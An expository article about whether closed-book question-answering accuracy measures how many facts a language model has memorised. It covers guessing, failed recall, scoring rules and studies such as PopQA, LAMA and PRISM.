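# Closed-book accuracy as a measure of memorisation in language models, and what distorts it

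## How accuracy without context is turned into a memorisation rate

Closed-book accuracy is the share of factual questions that a language model answers correctly without a document, search result or other helpful text in the prompt. Researchers often read it as a memorisation rate, the share of the tested facts that the model has memorised. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) coined the name "closed-book question answering" and compared the task to an exam for which a student has to learn everything beforehand. Memorising a fact in this sense means being able to state it in any wording, unlike verbatim memorisation, which means being able to reproduce a training text word for word.

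A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the prediction, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit a huge body of text. A base model has had only this training. Instruction tuning trains a base model further to answer requests, usually in a chat format. Neither kind of training produces a table of facts that someone could consult, so the obvious way to find out which facts a model holds is to test it with questions.

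People who build retrieval systems, which fetch documents and put them in the prompt, use closed-book accuracy to learn when a model can do without the documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found that closed-book accuracy fell for less popular subjects, and that fetching documents only for those subjects improved performance by up to 10% while halving the cost of running GPT-3. Closed-book accuracy also limits how much can be repaired when a fetched document is misleading. Across five models, *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured closed-book accuracies of 73.0% to 92.8% on the CounterFact dataset but only 39.4% to 61.2% on ConflictBank, so a method that steers a model back to its own answer has far fewer correct answers to recover on ConflictBank. Benchmark makers use closed-book tests to catch questions that a model may have seen in training, and developers use them to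 compare models.

### From a fact to a prompt

Each test question is usually based on a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Hungary, capital, Budapest). The tester gives the model the subject and relation and asks for the object. One template per relation turns a database of triples into thousands of prompts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* built its test, PopQA, this way, using about 14,000 questions from 16 relation types in the public database Wikidata.

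The simplest prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Hungary is", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which compares 31 models. Since a base model continues text, the tester checks whether the next word is "Budapest". *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) defines knowledge by this kind of test: a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___".

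An unfinished sentence can have many plausible continuations. A model could complete "The capital of Hungary is" with "one of the largest cities in Central Europe", which is a good continuation but doesn't show whether the model knows that the capital is Budapest. The question-and-answer prompt "Q: What is the capital of Hungary? A:" is more specific and leaves fewer plausible answers, as Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) observe of the same pair of prompts about Slovenia in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*.

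Testers can also show the model what an answer should look like by placing few-shot examples, which are solved questions about other facts, before the real question. Because the examples do not contain the answer, the prompt stays closed-book. *When Not to Trust Language Models* put 15 examples before each question for GPT-Neo and OPT but none for GPT-3, because the extra text would have cost more than $3,000. Its comparison between model families therefore mixes prompts with and without examples. If a model follows instructions, testers can also tell it to answer from its own knowledge. The prompt in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) begins "Answer the following question using your own knowledge only."

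It is unsettled how much the prompt's wording matters. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tried various templates and found the results fairly robust. Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for some relations, and argued that a score from any single template is a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model.

### Marking the answers

Exact match is the strictest of the common scoring rules. The scoring program converts the model's answer and the reference answer to lower case, strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and requires the two to be identical. If the reference is "Budapest", the answer "Budapest." passes but "Budapest, on the Danube" fails. "PSG" also fails when the reference is "Paris Saint-Germain", an example from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025).

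Exact match can reject many correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers it had marked wrong and agreed that only 62% were wrong. Another 20 differed from the reference only in phrasing, 20 were correct but missing from the reference list, and 17 were answers to questions that cannot be answered without knowing the date or article they refer to. After correcting for these cases, they put the model's accuracy at 57.8%, while their best models had scored about 35% under exact match.

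Substring match is more lenient and accepts any answer that contains the reference. If the reference is "Budapest", it accepts "Budapest, on the Danube", but also "Vienna, or possibly Budapest".

A second language model can instead judge whether an answer has the same meaning as the correct one. In one test, *RENDER* (2026) found that a judge gave scores 3.8 to 13.3 percentage points higher than substring match in every condition, though the order of the conditions stayed the same. The models in that test were given supporting text, so the size of the gap may differ for closed-book prompts.

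The rules a judge follows differ between studies. The judge prompt in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) has four grades and counts a wrong answer as wrong even if the model hedges it with "I think". *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests obscure facts with more than one verified account, separates complete recall from partial recall and treats any answer containing an error as a failure. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, give abstention (declining to answer) its own grade. Their headline score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. A model that attempts 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 300 right has an accuracy of 0.30 and a headline score of 0.43. Haas and colleagues also had an existing judge grade each answer ten times and examined the answers whose grades varied. One of these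 gave an astronomer's speed as 180 stars an hour, where the reference answer was 200.

The remaining rule compares the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers, so the model doesn't have to write one. The tester computes the probability of the correct answer, say Budapest, and of a wrong one, say Vienna, as continuations, and counts a success if Budapest's is higher. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) extend this to many candidates and record the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If Budapest scores higher than three of four wrong cities, the result is 0.75. They distrust a single written answer because a model builds it piece by piece and can end up with a wrong answer even though it assigns the right one a higher probability overall.

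Choosing between two candidates is much easier than producing a name without any options. Fouilhé and colleagues report small models that almost never produced the right author of a book but scored at least 50% on the two-candidate rule, where random guessing would score 50% on average.

### From share correct to share memorised

On PopQA, GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly and the largest GPT-Neo model 25%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* took this as a sign that large models memorise factual knowledge "to some extent". The bolder reading drops the qualification: 35% correct, so 35% memorised. It rests on two assumptions:

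- a right answer means that the fact is stored, in the sense that training has left it in the parameters;
- a wrong answer means that the fact is not stored.

Either can fail in the Hungarian case. A model may have learned only that Budapest is the Hungarian city people mention most, and give it as the answer to any question about a Hungarian city. Or the model may have memorised the fact but fail to produce it in response to this particular prompt.

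Benchmark makers disagree about what a right answer means when the model hasn't been given the source text. *LastingBench* (2025) removed the passages from reading tests and found that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still scored 0.35 on 2WikiMQA and 0.41 on HotpotQA. It read this as strong evidence that the models had memorised parts of the tests. *RECON* (2026) also tested models without the source text, using 1,604 questions of its own. It discarded the 190 that at least two of three models got right, labelling them "priors-guessable". I see a third possible explanation for the *LastingBench* scores, which is that a model could have learned the underlying facts from an encyclopedia without ever having seen the test questions.

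A little algebra keeps these possibilities apart:

A = s·r + (1 − s)·g

A is the closed-book accuracy, and s is the share of tested facts that are stored. The recall rate r is the share of stored facts that the model produces in answer to the prompt. The guess rate g is the share of facts not stored that it still gets right, by chance or from cues such as a person's name. The identity A = sr + (1 − s)g splits the right answers into those that come from stored facts and those that do not. It is true by definition, so it holds for any model and any test, but it does not imply that r and g stay constant when the model grows or the prompt changes.

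Treating accuracy as a memorisation rate assumes that r = 1 and g = 0, so A = s. In a hypothetical example, models X and Y are tested on 1,000 facts. For X, s = 0.5, r = 0.9 and g = 0.3. For Y, s = 0.8, r = 0.7 and g = 0.2.

| | Facts stored | Stored and recalled | Not stored, guessed right | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 500 | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Model Y | 800 | 560 | 40 | 600 |

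Models X and Y both score 0.60 on 1,000 facts, but X stores 500 of them and Y stores 800. Treating accuracy as the memorisation rate therefore overstates X's rate by ten percentage points, understates Y's by twenty, and ranks the models as equal. The gap is proportionally larger among the 400 facts each model gets wrong, of which X stores 50 and Y stores 240.

Accuracy can also equal s by coincidence, when correct guesses balance failed recalls, that is, when (1 − s)·g = s·(1 − r). The lower bound that Petroni and colleagues argue for is guaranteed only if guessing contributes nothing, and it fails for X, which stores fewer facts than its accuracy suggests.

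The scoring rule affects both r and g. Exact match lowers r because it rejects stored facts that the model outputs in the wrong form. The two-candidate rule raises g, to about 0.5 if the model picks at random between candidates it knows nothing about. With g = 0.5 and perfect recall, an accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to s = 0.2.

Medical testing has the same problem. A test misses some people who are ill and flags some who are healthy, so the share of positive tests is not the share of people who are ill. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. This method estimates both error rates on cases whose true status is known, then solves for the true share. In the notation used here, s = (A − g)/(r − g), provided that r and g differ. Closed-book testing usually lacks such known cases, which would be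 facts that a given model definitely has or has not stored.

*When Bayes goes bad* (2026) found in simulations that false positives cause most of the error when a disease is rare, and missed cases cause most of it when the disease is common. By the same arithmetic, guessing should cause most of the error in a memorisation rate for obscure facts, since few of them are stored, and failed recall should cause most of it for famous facts.

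Educational software also uses this idea. It allows for pupils who slip on a topic they have mastered or guess correctly on one they haven't, but the version in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) assumes the same slip and guess probabilities for every pupil. For language models, that would mean assuming that r and g are the same for every model, which a comparison between models has to establish.

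Even a correct s would describe only the facts in the test. Haas and colleagues kept questions that leading models got wrong so that future models would have room to improve. A score on their test is useful for ranking models, but it does not estimate how much of the world's trivia a model has stored.

### The memorisation ratio under conflict

The memorisation rate differs from a similarly named quantity in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which measures how often a model keeps to the original answer when a passage contradicts it. The paper gave models questions together with passages altered to contradict the true answer. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

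They counted how often a model gave the original answer, p_o, and how often it gave the substitute, p_s, and defined the memorisation ratio as

M_R = p_o/(p_o + p_s)

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) quote figures from that work, in which 17% of answers matched the original and 47% matched the substitute. The ratio is therefore 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. It excludes the remaining 36% of answers, which matched neither.

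The Hungarian counterpart would be "The capital of Hungary is London. Q: What is the capital of Hungary? A:". The memorised-answer rate under conflict is how often a model gives the true answer to such prompts. It corresponds to p_o, which the ratio rescales. Closed-book accuracy depends on what the model has stored and whether it produces it when asked. The rate under conflict also depends on whether the model answers from its parameters or from the text in the prompt. A model could name every capital in a closed-book test and still follow the false statement every time under conflict, which might be what the builders of a retrieval system want.

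The ratio can change greatly for reasons that have little to do with what the model has stored. Chen and colleagues compared question-answering systems built on the same pretrained model. The ratio was 14.1% with one retrieved passage per question in training and testing, and 3.6% with 100 passages. They attribute such differences to retrieval quality during training, because the system learns to copy from the passages when they nearly always contain the answer.

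A low ratio can therefore mean either that the model knew the answer but followed the context, or that it never knew the answer. Longpre and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before they altered the passage, but the model had been given the original passage and could have read the answer there. Du and colleagues, who compute the ratio separately for each question about an entity, note that the model may not know the original answer to some of the questions with the lowest ratios, and that the ratio cannot be used to distinguish these questions from the rest.

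The remedy is a closed-book baseline, in which the tester first asks each question without a passage and keeps the results separate. *RAG-Stress* (2026) sets this split before introducing any edited evidence, and computes its misleading rate only over questions that the model answered correctly closed-book. Fouilhé and colleagues ran such a baseline and found that some near-zero rates under conflict came from small models that could not name the book's author even without a conflicting passage. But the baseline is also a closed-book test, so a question that the model answers correctly by luck is still counted as one it knows.

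## The view that a correct answer shows a memorised fact

On the simplest view of closed-book accuracy, a model that gives the right answer without help has memorised the fact, and lucky answers are too rare to change the total much. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) holds that a model can do well on closed-book questions only if it can store the facts in its parameters. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) go further in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They take any correct answer to reflect stored knowledge, because their models see only the question.

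### The argument from arbitrary facts

The argument for this view is that testers ask for facts nobody can work out from first principles, such as a person's date of birth. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives 2.345754 < 8.754 as an example of a systematic fact. A model can get this right without having seen the two numbers together, because it can learn the general rule. No rule gives a person's date of birth, so a model has to have seen the fact itself in training.

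Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this idea into a definition. They call facts arbitrary if each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays are their main example. A model that has never seen a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, however large the model is, however well it reasons and however many other birthdays it knows. The guess rate g in the identity A = sr + (1 − s)g is then about 0.3%. If a model scored 35% on birthdays, correct guesses would account for less than 0.2 of those 35 percentage points.

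On this view, a correct answer must come from the model's parameters, because a closed-book prompt does not contain the answer and the model cannot look it up. If guessing cannot explain the answer, the fact must have been stored there during training.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the most careful recent version of this view. One of Li's examples is the year in which students at a Chinese university started an annual hacking contest, 2014, which a model cannot work out by reasoning. Li concedes that a model could narrow a founding year to a plausible range, say 1500 to 2025. But picking one of the roughly 500 years in that range still takes about nine bits of information, which the model has to store.

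Li also tries to remove questions that a model could answer without having memorised the answer. The test leaves out questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as the systematic names of chemical elements. For questions about computer scientists, naming the person's research field earns only half marks, because a model could often guess it. For full marks, the model must also name a real paper, system, institution or co-author.

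These precautions are needed because a guess also comes from the model's parameters. If a model gives English as an island's official language only because English is common on islands, it has used something from training without having stored that island's language. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) points out that a right answer can also come from combining several stored facts. For the argument to establish that a particular fact is stored, g must therefore be close to zero, and whether it is depends on the questions.

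### From filled blanks to closed books

Petroni and colleagues built the first large test of this kind, LAMA, in 2019 from fill-in-the-blank sentences. Its largest part covers about 34,000 Wikidata facts in 41 relations. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model trained to predict hidden words, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capitals, but 24.3% on many-to-many relations.

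Petroni and colleagues also calculated that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% overall, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score, without using any information about the subjects. For one-to-one relations this method would score only 1.8%, so it cannot explain BERT-large's 74.5%. On dates of birth, in another part of the test, BERT-large scored 1.4%, slightly less than the 1.9% this method would score. They warned that a model may score well only because it has learned which words tend to occur together.

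A year later, Roberts and colleagues replaced the blanks with ordinary questions. They took T5, a model that had learned by filling gaps in web text, and trained it further on pairs of questions and answers with no accompanying passages. They wrote that the model must "look up information" in its parameters to answer a question. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy rose from 23.8% for the version with 220 million parameters to 42.3% for the one with 11 billion.

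The extra training could have taught T5 some of the answers, but accuracy usually levelled off after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps, which suggests that T5 was mainly learning how to respond to a question. Roberts and colleagues also noticed that T5 made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure, and such answers will sometimes be right by accident.

### PopQA

In 2022 *When Not to Trust Language Models* used closed-book accuracy to measure how much factual knowledge models memorise. Existing tests covered mostly well-known subjects, so its PopQA questions cover a much wider range. The paper drew facts at random from Wikidata but gave more weight to well-known subjects, because obscure ones would otherwise have filled the test. It included at most 2,000 facts for each relation.

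The 16 relations are occupation, place of birth, genre, father, mother, country, producer, director, screenwriter, composer, author, colour, religion, sport, capital, and the place that a city is the capital of. The template for authors, for example, is "Who is the author of [book]?" A response counts as correct if it contains any of the answers that Wikidata lists.

The paper measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Page views stand in for how often the web discusses the subject, and so for how often it is likely to appear in a model's training text. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but it takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text.

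The paper tested ten models from three families:

| Family | Versions | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters | 15 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3, 2.7, 6 and 20 billion parameters | 15 |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 and davinci-003 | 0 |

The 15 examples came from the 15 relations other than the one in the question. A model asked for a film's director therefore saw no other director question whose answer it could copy.

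GPT-3 scored 35% overall and the largest GPT-Neo model scored 25%, but accuracy varied widely with the popularity of the subject. In almost every relation, models did better on popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 views a month. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, while davinci-003 scored 19%. The paper concluded that models of any practical size would continue to miss most obscure facts.

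Models have since learned many more of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* takes its questions from web pages that developers' quality filters usually remove from training data. The best three of the 32 models it tested, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2% to 3% of the questions. This test is more lenient than PopQA in one way, because a model avoids outright failure by giving any one of a question's verified answers. Some of the subjects are also famous. For example, one question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, and both 26 and 27 August 1910 count as correct.

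The best models still fail on many obscure questions, though. They score only about 22% to 28% on the hardest of Li's seven levels of question, and Li attributes part of that score to lucky or partly informed guesses.

### Memorised by definition

Li, Zhao and Wen (2024), in *ROME*, define memorisation as a correct answer instead of inferring it from one. They sort test items into "memorized" and "non-memorized" according to what Llama 2 produces, then look for differences between the two groups. One of their datasets has 850 English idioms. The model is given all but the last word, as in "No pain, no", and counts as having memorised the idiom if its next word is "gain". Idioms suit the argument from arbitrary facts fairly well, because the literal meaning of the other words often doesn't reveal the ending.

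The second dataset from Li and colleagues, 1,573 pairs of celebrities and parents, exposes a problem with the definition. If the model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but cannot name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the first item counts as memorised and the second does not. They chose pairs for which the model got the first question right and the second wrong, so each family relationship appears in both groups. The definition sorts questions by whether the model can answer them, but it doesn't establish whether the underlying fact is in the parameters, because it classifies the same fact as both memorised and not memorised.

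Fastowski and colleagues also started with questions that models answered correctly, taking 1,000 for each model and dataset. The models first answered at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word. The researchers then raised the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to appear, and asked each question ten times at every setting. In some cases, the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models had not stored those facts robustly. Some of the answers that changed could instead have been guesses, since at temperature zero a model gives its top answer even if it is only slightly more probable than the next.

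### What the link with popularity shows

If right answers come from stored facts, models should do worse on facts that rarely appear in their training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a version of this mathematically for base models. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. PopQA's results fit the same pattern, though it uses page views instead of counting how often a fact appears in the training text.

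An experiment in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) gives stronger support than a correlation can. The paper grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents the training text contained and picked 100 questions from each group. It then deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did significantly worse than the original on questions that had had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had had few. Many of the original model's right answers must therefore have depended on those documents, not just on general skill at guessing.

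PopQA has no such comparison, and popular facts may be easier to guess. A model could have stored the names of a few famous film directors but not which films they made. If it answered every question about a film's director with one of those names, it would still be right more often about well-known films than about obscure ones, because famous directors made more of the well-known films.

BERT-large showed some signs of giving common answers regardless of the subject. Petroni and colleagues found that its accuracy rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did. In tests on PopQA, the accuracy of newer and mostly much larger models did depend on the subject's popularity, so giving common answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation for their correct answers.

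The link between popularity and accuracy also varies by relation. For occupation, author and director, accuracy was fairly low and, in larger models, often strongly correlated with popularity. For country and sport, accuracy was higher and the correlation weaker, with no visible trend for country. *When Not to Trust Language Models* attributes this to guessing, either from clues in the subject's name or by giving the most common answer, such as red when asked for a colour. Its overall scores include these relations, so the 35% for GPT-3 mixes answers that the paper treats as memorised with answers that it describes as possible guesses.

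The absence of a trend does not prove that a model is guessing. Texts about a small town usually mention its country, so a model may well have stored the country of a town that few people look up. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest something similar for the largest Qwen3 models. When a prompt contradicts what they have memorised, these models still give the memorised capitals of rarely mentioned countries about as often as those of often-mentioned ones, possibly because they were trained on so much text that even the rare capitals are firmly stored.

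### An obscure author and an official language

Who wrote an obscure book is close to an arbitrary fact, because there are a great many possible names and the title rarely narrows them down. Suppose a model has stored who wrote 50 out of 1,000 such books, always recalls those names, and guesses correctly on one in a thousand of the rest. It will get about 51 right, 50 of them from storage, so its accuracy of 5.1% is almost the same as its memorisation rate of 5%.

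A country's official language is relatively easy to guess, because a few languages serve many countries and neighbouring countries often share one. Suppose a model has stored the official languages of 40 out of 100 countries and guesses correctly for three-quarters of the other 60. It will get 85 right, but 45 of those will be guesses. Reading its accuracy as a memorisation rate would give 85% instead of 40%.

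On LAMA's question about the official language of Mauritius, BERT-large ranked English first, just ahead of French, and this counted as correct. Britain and France both ruled the island, so a model that had only narrowed the choice to the two colonial languages could have given the same answer without having memorised the fact.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' closed-book baseline, GPT-2 and the versions of Pythia with up to 2.8 billion parameters did not name the correct author for any of 500 books. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters scored 85% or more on official languages. Fouilhé and colleagues take the first result to mean that the models that failed had not stored the books' authors, and the second to mean that the models that scored well had memorised the languages.

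The second conclusion is open to doubt, because an accuracy of 85% could include many guesses, as in the example above. The zero for authors shows that these models could not guess authors, so if a similar model does name the right author, it has very probably stored the fact. But the zero does not show that nothing was stored, since a model can fail to produce a fact it has stored. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret the same models' scores on the two-candidate rule as a preference for the right author, but only scores well above chance would be evidence of a stored fact.

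A low score is more convincing evidence that a model holds few facts when there is an independent reason to expect that. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text so that they would pick up few facts. One with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% on LAMA, compared with 34.7% for its counterpart trained on ordinary text. The paper concludes that its models hold very little factual knowledge, and the training method supports this as well as the score.

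### Cheap enough for every model

The practical defence of closed-book accuracy is that anyone can measure it. The test needs only questions, answers and a way to send text to the model. In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* put all 14,282 PopQA questions to both versions of GPT-3 for $13. Searching the training text is much harder. Li and colleagues decided against it partly because Llama 2's training text contains 2 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Developers also often keep this text private. Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers requires access that many companies don't give, so Fouilhé and colleagues could study only models with downloadable weights.

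Li tested 201 models from 27 developers, 97 of them proprietary, and used the scores to estimate how large the proprietary ones are. Li reasoned that storing facts takes parameters, so a model that can answer more obscure questions must have more of them. Li fitted the relationship on 93 models of known size. When Li predicted each model's size from a fit to the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. Scores that were mostly luck would not track size so closely. But a guess rate that rose steadily with size could produce the same relationship, so the precautions against guessing matter here too.

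The estimates are clearly wrong for some proprietary models. They are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to the later versions refusing to answer more often, rather than to the models shrinking. An "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so Li treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

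## The view that accuracy overstates memorisation because models guess

A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or only because her name looks Swedish. The scoring program marks the answer right either way. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that researchers have treated too many right answers as recalled facts. On this view, the guess rate g in the identity A = sr + (1 − s)g is too large to ignore, and accuracy overstates how much a model has memorised.

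### Cues in the subject

Some questions contain the answer in the name of their subject. A model can say which city the University of Oxford is in without having memorised any fact about the university. Models follow this cue even when the resulting answer makes no sense. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". Saynova and colleagues had taken the name from a fantasy name generator. A tester can remove such questions by checking whether the answer shares text with the subject.

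People's names give subtler cues. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020), in *E-BERT*, imagine asking someone for the native languages of two French actors. The person gets Jean Marais right but Daniel Ceccaldi wrong, misled by his Italian-sounding name. The person scores 50%, but you would doubt that they knew the answer about Marais. BERT also gave languages that suited people's names when it had no factual basis for them. Guessing this way works well on LAMA, the test that Petroni and colleagues built, because people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian.

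Poerner and colleagues therefore filter the questions. They ask BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:", then do the same for "Marais". If French comes up for either name, they delete the question, because they consider a correct answer about the actor insufficient evidence of knowledge. Otherwise, they accept a correct answer as sufficient evidence.

The filter shows that BERT could have guessed, not that it did. A model may have stored both that Jean is a French name and that Marais spoke French. The questions that survive the filter are more informative. Where the name suggests the wrong answer, as Ceccaldi's does, a guess from the name will fail, so a right answer very probably comes from a stored fact. But accuracy on these questions could understate memorisation if the name leads the model to answer wrongly when it has stored the right answer.

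### Cues in the sentence pattern

A sentence pattern can favour an answer whatever the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured this in BERT-large in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess*. For each relation, they gave the model full prompts such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" and recorded the distribution of its answers. Then they blanked out the name, leaving "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to answers for the final blank. Without a subject, these probabilities can depend only on the pattern, yet their correlation with the distribution of answers to the full prompts was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. This held for hand-written prompts, prompts mined from text and prompts found by automatic search.

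The resemblance would be harmless if most people in the test really had been born in the cities that the pattern favours, so Cao and colleagues ran the full prompts on a new test, WIKI-UNI, which covers the same 41 relations as LAMA but uses every answer to a relation equally often. On average, a relation's five most common answers account for 48% of the questions in LAMA and under 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's five most frequent answers still covered 52% of the questions in WIKI-UNI, compared with 58% in LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the model chooses among answers that the pattern favours and the subject moderately influences the choice.

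Some of the fall may also have occurred because evening out the answers brings in more facts about rarely mentioned places and things, and BERT-large may have stored fewer of those. BERT-large's answers also depend on the subject more than the word "guessing" suggests, since a model that gave one fixed answer per relation could score only about 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT-large's score.

The results for different prompts are harder to dismiss as evidence of guessing. Mined prompts raised BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA from 30.4% to 39.5%, and automatically found ones raised it to 40.4%. The kinds of prompt that scored higher also produced answers closer to LAMA's answer distribution when the subject was left out. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% and "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second prompt asks about birthplaces,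 so its higher score is unlikely to reflect better recall of workplaces. This weakens the argument of Petroni and colleagues that any single template gives a lower bound on what a model has stored, because a tester who tries many templates and keeps the best may be selecting for lucky guesses.

### Associations in the training text

A third source of right answers is how often words appear together in the training text. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may answer "Chicago" to any question about Obama and a place. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) set out to show that such statistics cause a model's answers rather than merely correlate with them. Altering the text and retraining the models would have tested this directly but was impractical, so they used statistical methods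 for estimating causes from observational data. They studied 32 BERT-like models, all trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, both of which they could search.

Their method compares closely matched cases. The web browser Safari, for example, appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They check whether the model answers the same prompt about Safari with "Apple" more often than with "Google". To detect a model that answers "Apple" whatever the prompt, they include prompts where the association doesn't indicate the correct answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___". In one of their examples, a model completes "Paris is not the capital of ___" with "France".

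For BERT-base, an answer became 18.5 percentage points more likely if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text. Appearing most often with the pattern added 12.4 points, and the presence of the exact sentence in the training text added only 3.0. Elazar and colleagues ran the same analysis on untrained models with random parameters and found that appearing most often with the subject had almost no effect.

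The effects vary greatly between relations. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the effect of the subject's companion averaged 57.6 points for capitals, 1.9 for places of birth and 0.01 for occupations. A bare association between Paris and France might therefore explain part of BERT-large's high score on LAMA's one-to-one relations, such as capitals. A model with this association has stored something specific to Paris, but not necessarily the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because the association would produce "France" for other relations too.

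Elazar and colleagues accept that an educated guess is reasonable when the training text never gave the answer, but they view their own results differently because the facts they tested come from Wikipedia. Their estimates depend on the untestable assumption that they accounted for every factor that influences both the text statistics and the answers. A small or absent effect for a relation is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned those facts properly or learned nothing about them. The relative effects of the cues also depend on the model. In a version of RoBERTa-base that they trained on the same text, the pattern had an effect of 16.6 points and the subject's companion only 5.8.

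### Sorting answers with PRISM

Saynova and colleagues combine several of these cues in PRISM, a procedure for collecting prompts on which a given model is probably guessing or probably recalling. They distinguish four scenarios, shown here with completions from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | What the model does | Prompt and completion |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Continues a text without stating a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" – "the" |
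| Guesswork | States a fact without confidence | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" – "Russia" (the true answer is Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | States a fact confidently because of a cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" – "Canada" (an invented person) |
| Exact fact recall | States a fact it has memorised | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" – "Singapore" |

PRISM uses three criteria to assign answers to these scenarios. The first is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt has to give a subject and a relation, and the answer has to be of the right type, such as a place when the relation is birthplace.

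The second criterion is confidence. Each of the seven relations has at least five paraphrased templates, such as "[X] was born in" and "[X] is originally from". An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five of the paraphrases. It counts as guesswork if it is in the top three for only one paraphrase and the subject is so obscure that the model probably hasn't memorised the fact.

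The third criterion is whether the answer depends on a cue, and PRISM applies three filters to find out:

- The overlap filter looks for the answer in the subject's name.
- The name filter asks the model to complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:", or the same sentence with "city", and checks whether the answer is among the ten most probable completions.
- The prompt filter replaces the subject with "He", "She", "It" or a similar placeholder and again checks the ten most probable completions.

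Filters alone cannot show whether a model answered from a cue or from memory, so Saynova and colleagues also control what the model could have memorised. For heuristics recall, they use invented people, places, bands and companies, after checking that no Wikidata entry has the same name. They keep the confident answers that trigger exactly one type of filter. For exact fact recall, they use real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had an average view rate above 1,000 in 2019, and keep the confident, correct answers that trigger no filter. This left 191 facts for GPT-2 XL, 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B. The thresholds are deliberately strict to yield clean examples, so these counts do not estimate how much each model has stored.

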